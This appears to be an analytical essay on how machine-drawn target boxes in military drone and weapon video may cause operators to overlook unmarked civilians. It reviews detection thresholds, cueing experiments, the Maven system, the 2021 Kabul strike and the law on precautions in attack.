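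An invented example shows what the threshold can and can't change. A drone's camera shows ten vehicles on a village road. Six belong to an armed group and four to civilians, and two civilians are standing beside one of the armed group's trucks. The detector has a single class, "military vehicle". It gives the armed group's vehicles scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.82, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.35, and the civilian vehicles 0.76, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15. The regions around the two people score only 0.02 and 0.01, because people don't look like vehicles.

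| Threshold | Military vehicles with a box | Military vehicles without a box | Civilian vehicles with a box | People with a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.30 makes the software box three military vehicles it had missed, but also adds three false boxes. The software doesn't box the two people at any useful threshold. At 0.005 it would box them, but it would label them as military vehicles and probably box much of the road too. Even a perfect detector of military vehicles, with six correct boxes and no false ones, would leave both people unmarked.

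Developers can add a class for people. AirMed&Rescue, a trade publication, describes search-and-rescue software that detects objects such as vehicles or pedestrians in airborne video and filters out the background. Adding the class would reduce the problem but not remove it. If software boxes 90 percent of people and misses each person independently, it will leave at least one person unmarked in 19 percent of scenes with two civilians. An operator who is used to seeing boxes on people might assume that nobody else is there. A box labeled "person" also doesn't distinguish a civilian from a fighter.

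Objects that differ from the training images cause further errors. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) point out in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* that current classifiers perform poorly in complex surroundings that no set of training images can fully represent. Tweedell warns that aided target recognition can fail in situations its developers didn't train it for, or when adversaries change their appearance or tactics. He adds that relevant, accurately labeled military images are extremely difficult to obtain.

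### What current systems mark

The most widely used American example is probably the Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Defense Department started in 2017. In 2018, Defense Daily reported that the project had deployed software for analyzing full-motion video to commands in Africa and the Middle East. By March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, every US combatant command had the system, and the Pentagon planned to give it stable long-term funding.

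The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* says that the system's training images included at least 4 million pictures of military objects such as warships. On the display, yellow boxes show potential targets, and blue boxes show friendly forces or no-strike zones. A blue box can therefore mark a hospital on a no-strike list, but a family walking past a target would be unmarked unless the display has other marks that public accounts leave out.

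Analysts also use Maven on a scale that makes it hard to look around every box. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and other imagery for the US government, was paying $28 million to give more analysts access. The agency's director said AI helps it sift through millions of detections a day. Looking around a million boxes for five seconds each would take one analyst about 174 eight-hour shifts.

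The US Army is developing similar software for small drones. Soldiers currently watch the video themselves, often for long periods, to search large areas. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes an Army trial in California in which a drone launched, searched an area and sent back the targets it detected without further human action. The results appeared on a map application that soldiers already carry. The program's lead said the Army had not yet fielded aided target recognition, apparently referring to small drones. A squad leader liked being able to choose which detected target to nominate for attack. But a soldier who looks mainly at a list or map of detections instead of the video has little chance of noticing a person the software did not detect.

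Other developers apply detection software to cameras that watch for drones. In September 2025, L3Harris (2025) announced a test with Shield AI in which software detected several classes of drone in visible-light and infrared video. L3Harris said the software worked faster and at longer range than current systems, even when buildings or clouds partly hid the drone. Vision Systems Design's *Teledyne FLIR OEM Launches Prism Counter-UAS Software* describes a product that detects movement, passes the results to an object detector, and then uses a tracker to reduce false alarms and follow each object. With such systems, the unmarked object that an operator misses might be a rescue helicopter behind the drone.

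Public information about weapon sights is older, and some of it is promotional. 19FortyFive's *ARCAS Could the Army Soon Merge an M4 Rifle and a Computer* (2021) describes a rifle sight that can recognize and track a target at up to 580 meters and might be able to tell friends from enemies. NAVSEA, the US Navy command that builds and maintains ships, describes software its engineers developed to detect and track targets for the guns of a future Army combat vehicle.

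Developers mostly publicize what their software can find. They generally don't publish the full list of classes, the threshold operators use, or how often a civilian near a marked target goes unmarked. It is also unclear how much the screen shows about the quality of the search. According to the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a target recognizer can report on its own condition and the quality of incoming images as well as on targets. Without that information, an operator can't tell whether part of the picture has no boxes because nothing is there or because haze has lowered every score.

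### Tests with soldiers and simulated civilians

Few tests of aided target recognition have included both an unmarked person whom participants should report and a comparison without boxes.

Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, tested how well 28 soldiers in a virtual environment could detect human figures and identify them as friendly or hostile, with and without a system that cued some of the figures. The system helped them detect targets, especially at night. The soldiers were also better at telling friend from foe among cued targets than uncued ones.

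That comparison includes unmarked threats, but it doesn't show that the cues made soldiers worse at identifying them. To show that, the experimenters would have to compare the unmarked figures with equally visible figures in scenes without the system. Soldiers could also detect more figures overall while missing more of the unmarked ones, as can happen with cancers that software fails to mark.

Reiner and colleagues also varied which kind of figure the system tended to cue. In some conditions it favored hostile figures and in others friendly ones, so the cue itself was evidence of identity. If mistaking a friend for an enemy is as costly as the reverse, an ideal observer should call a figure hostile when its appearance favors "hostile" by more than

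β = share of friendly figures / share of hostile figures

If 80 percent of cued figures are hostile, β is 0.25, so the observer should call a cued figure hostile even if its appearance is up to four times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. The soldiers adjusted in this direction but by less than the ideal amount, a pattern psychologists call "sluggish beta". This caution may be desirable when shooting a friend would be worse than letting an enemy pass.

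The most direct test of missed civilians is *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony and colleagues, 2022). Forty active-duty soldiers guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. On each trial, they judged from an approaching soldier's camouflage whether to shoot him or let him pass. They also had to report a civilian who could appear in one of four windows. The approaching soldier had a yellow box in one block of 24 trials, a soft yellow glow in another and no mark in a third. In the blocks with marks, the system also wrongly marked about a third of the civilians walking around the scene.

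Participants reported 87.5 percent of the civilians in the windows, and neither the box nor the glow made a reliable overall difference. Judging by the number of trials, the experiment would usually have detected an increase of about 5 misses per 100, and almost certainly one as large as in the 1998 Army experiment, where detection of the nuclear device fell from 72 to 53 percent.

But the civilian was easy to notice. Gardony and colleagues point out that the figure moved constantly, appeared in about 80 percent of trials and was never far from the center of the view. Participants who didn't look directly at the civilian still reported it 72 percent of the time. The boxes also barely helped participants find the approaching soldier, who could appear in only four places. A cue that doesn't change where people look is unlikely to draw their attention away from anything else, so the result is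 weak evidence about boxes that do speed up a difficult search.

A secondary result suggests that a mark can do some harm. On half the trials, the civilian appeared only while the participant was looking at the approaching soldier. With the glow, participants reported 81 percent of these civilians, compared with 90 percent of those who appeared at a preset time. There was no reliable difference with the box or with no mark. The glow may simply have been a poor design, since several participants said it made their eyes uncomfortable.

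In a 2024 experiment, Gardony, Whitig and Okano made the civilian harder to notice by keeping the figure still in the window, but every approaching soldier had a box, and the civilian was there only to keep participants busy. The published results cover friend-or-foe errors, not missed civilians. In some blocks, a bar or a row of dots above the box showed an estimate of how likely the soldier was to be an enemy. With a distant soldier in clear camouflage, 18 percent of participants' "enemy" answers were wrong with the box alone and 33 percent with the dots added. The margins of error overlap, but Gardony and colleagues conclude that participants trusted the estimate more, and were less cautious about calling someone an enemy, when the soldier was hard to see.

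Experiments by Brendan Kelley's group measured performance only on targets that the system cued. In *2D and 3D Augmented Reality Attention Cueing Comparisons in 3D Target Search* (Kelley, Wickens and colleagues, 2024), participants searched the windows of a virtual building for a hostile fighter. Some of the other windows held people in non-hostile clothes as distractors, so failing to notice them was not an error. Participants found the fighter fastest when a line led from the center of the view to him, and a three-dimensional arrow was the slowest and least accurate cue.

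The group's later experiment was closer to a real search because the scene surrounded the participant and contained many targets. Kelley, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Cueing While Visually Searching a 360 Degree Environment*, put ten targets and twenty distractors in 70 possible windows and doorways. Participants didn't know how many targets there were and decided for themselves when to stop. The system cued whichever target was closest to their field of view. NUI Lab, which lists the experiment among its work, says a guidance line saved 7.47 seconds. Because the system made no mistakes, the experiment could show how much cues help but not what happens when the system fails to cue a person.

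Work on rifle sights at the Army Research Laboratory has focused on designing the aid. *Intelligent squad weapon* (2019) discusses how a sight could present the software's findings and use feedback from the soldier. Rexwinkle, Moore and colleagues (2019) identify gaps in research on combining soldiers with target recognition in scopes and head-up displays. Tweedell describes an experimental rifle that fires only when the aim point is within a set area of the target. Researchers planned to use it to predict how the size of that area and the way the sight marks the target affect the chance of a hit. A soldier could do well on that measure without noticing a civilian behind the target.

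A different design marks only what a person has overlooked. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) had 25 military students command a simulated convoy mission with three drones. An eye tracker recorded where they looked on the main map. A message or flashing box appeared if they had not noticed an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds. Students performed better with these cues, although 88 percent said they had not noticed them.

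The system could do this only because the simulation registered every important event. Software can't check whether the operator has looked at a civilian it hasn't detected. It could still point out parts of the picture that nobody has looked at since a box appeared, without having to recognize what is there.

### From the laboratory to weapon video

The percentages from these experiments don't predict how a drone crew or a gunner would perform, because some differences between the laboratory and real operations should increase misses and others should reduce them.

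Real operators know that failing to notice a civilian may get that person killed. The SEEV model of attention predicts that people look more at things they consider important, so higher stakes should reduce misses. Fear may have the opposite effect on a soldier under fire by narrowing attention to the immediate threat, but a distant drone crew is not in that danger. Both predictions come from general research on attention, not from tests of target boxes with real stakes.

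Training should lower misses somewhat, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it removes them. In the helmet-aiming experiment by Van der Burg, Groen and colleagues, the pilots had an average of about 3,000 flight hours. When correcting the aircraft's bank, they moved the stick the wrong way an average of 3.9 times with the easier aiming circle, compared with 2.8 times without aiming. This is evidence that experienced people neglect one task for another, but it doesn't show that they overlook civilians. Monfort and colleagues judged that finding tanks in a picture required no military training, so they did not recruit soldiers. Recognizing that a blurred figure beside a tank is a civilian may require much more training.

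A larger crew should also lower misses. A drone crew usually includes a pilot and a sensor operator, and analysts elsewhere may watch the same video. If each of two people misses a civilian with probability m, the chance that both miss is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 30 percent of civilians independently, both miss only 9 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss almost 20 percent. Two people watching the same boxes are likely to neglect the same places, so a second viewer should help most if that person sees the video without boxes or has the specific job of looking for civilians. A soldier with a rifle sight has nobody else looking through it.

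The time available varies more between military tasks than between most experiments. A crew that watches a house for an hour can look around it many times, although people become less alert during long watches. A gunner may have only a few seconds. In Gardony's 2022 experiment, participants took an average of 15.7 seconds to decide whether the approaching soldier was an enemy, and they were wrong about 7 percent of the time when his camouflage was clear. In the 2024 version, which used points and occasional sudden endings to encourage speed, participants took 3.3 seconds and were wrong on 27 percent of the clear patterns. Other changes may have contributed, but the comparison suggests that haste considerably reduces accuracy.

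Movement could make people easier or harder to notice. When the camera is steady, a walking person stands out from the still background, so operators should miss fewer people than in the many experiments that used photographs. The moving civilian in Gardony's 2022 experiment was easy to notice even from the corner of the eye. But when the camera moves, the whole picture moves and a walking person stands out less. People also disappear behind walls and vehicles, so the operator may have only a moment to see them. Movement doesn't help the operator notice someone sitting still, and a box that jumps slightly from frame to frame may attract even more attention.

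A narrow view has more complicated effects. The width of ground that a camera shows is approximately

width = 2R tan(θ/2)

where R is the distance and θ is the angle of view. From 5 kilometers away, a 1-degree view covers about 87 meters. On an image 1,920 pixels wide, a person half a meter across is then about 11 pixels wide. A 30-degree view covers about 2.7 kilometers, and the same person fills less than one pixel. Zooming in should reduce misses within the picture, because people look larger and there are fewer other objects to search.

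Zooming in also hides anyone outside the picture. A person 100 meters from a target in the center of the 1-degree view would have to walk for about 40 seconds to enter it. Attention does not cause this kind of miss, but aided target recognition may make it more common. The Army's small-drone software is designed to follow high-priority targets after finding them. If the camera stays on the boxed object, the software's choice of target also determines which surroundings the operator can see.

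Operators are probably more likely to miss things they rarely see, and this is one of the better-supported predictions. The Flinders experiments found a clearer effect of cueing when the unmarked threat appeared only once, and people in other experiments often missed rare targets. Civilians appeared so often in Gardony's 2022 experiment that participants had good reason to keep looking for them. Operators watching a town may expect civilians just as strongly, but they are more likely to miss a child beside a truck in the desert after weeks of seeing only armed men there.

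### How operators use the time that boxes save

Boxes could also help operators notice civilians. An operator who finds the target sooner has more time to examine the surroundings, and one who is less tired may examine them better. The Army says its small-drone program aims to reduce fatigue and improve situational awareness. In one of the earlier flight experiments, pilots whose display made steering easier were more likely to notice a change in the weather on a map.

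Suppose an operator has 15 seconds before deciding. Finding the target takes 10 seconds without a box and 5 seconds with one, about what the arrow saved in the toy-block experiment. That leaves either 5 or 10 seconds to check the surroundings. If the chance of noticing an unmarked civilian after checking for t seconds is

1 − e^(−t/8)

then the operator notices 46 percent of civilians in 5 seconds and 71 percent in 10. An operator with boxes has the advantage only by spending more than half of the remaining 10 seconds on the surroundings. In practice, the break-even point would be higher, because an operator without a box may also notice the civilian while searching for the target.

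These figures are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how operators use the time they save. Participants in Warden's desktop experiment seem to have spent some of it looking for unmarked explosive devices, but they had instructions to do so. Without similar instructions, an operator may spend the extra seconds studying the box or move on to the next target.

Commanders may also use the saved time to attack more targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which it describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although many teams work at once and planners may have studied some targets for months. The figure shows that faster software can lead to more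 strikes, but not whether anyone was watching video with target boxes during a particular strike. If the number of people checking targets doesn't grow as quickly as the number of strikes, each target gets less human attention.

### Precautions in attack and human judgment

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified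 the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

A box mainly helps the operator verify the target. An operator can correctly confirm that a boxed vehicle is a missile launcher and still miss a civilian beside it, which makes the estimate of civilian harm too low. The duty to cancel doesn't correct this mistake, because the civilian's presence never becomes apparent to the person who could stop the attack.

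That omission isn't necessarily a breach of the law. Lawyers generally judge a decision by the information reasonably available at the time, and many states define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances. An operator who checked carefully and missed someone may have done everything required. The case against a commander is stronger if the crew had time to look at the surroundings with the boxes off and nobody asked them to. The same check may not be feasible when an armed drone is seconds away from a crowded base.

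Such a check seems reasonable even if boxes only occasionally cause a miss, because it is a small burden when a crew has time and the harm from failing to notice a civilian is severe. It would also help with misses that have nothing to do with boxes. Military lawyers could still object that the evidence is too weak to make the check a duty. The experiment with soldiers and civilians in windows found no overall harm from boxes, and switching them off could make operators slower or less accurate with the target.

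Such a miss occurred before a US drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike, said the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, but the child was easy to miss in real time. He attributed the strike to errors that included confirmation bias and poor communication. He mentioned no machine-drawn boxes or other machine cues in his public findings, so the strike is evidence about how people watch video but not about the effects of cueing.

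The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that designs allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't set one level for every weapon. If software only cues possible targets and a person selects which ones to engage, it treats the weapon as semi-autonomous. Such weapons generally don't need the special review by senior officials that many autonomous weapons do.

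An operator who approves a box therefore fits the directive's description of human control, but the approval shows only that the operator judged the boxed object, not that anyone looked at the people nearby. The directive also requires realistic testing and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. Testers could examine tunneling under those requirements, although the directive doesn't specifically call for it.

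A test that counts how often operators correctly approve or reject boxed vehicles would not detect the problem. Testers would need footage in which unboxed people sometimes stand near a correctly boxed vehicle. Some crews could watch the footage with the boxes on and others with the boxes off, and each crew could report everyone they thought an attack might harm. The crews should not know that the test concerns civilians, because they would then look for them more carefully than usual.
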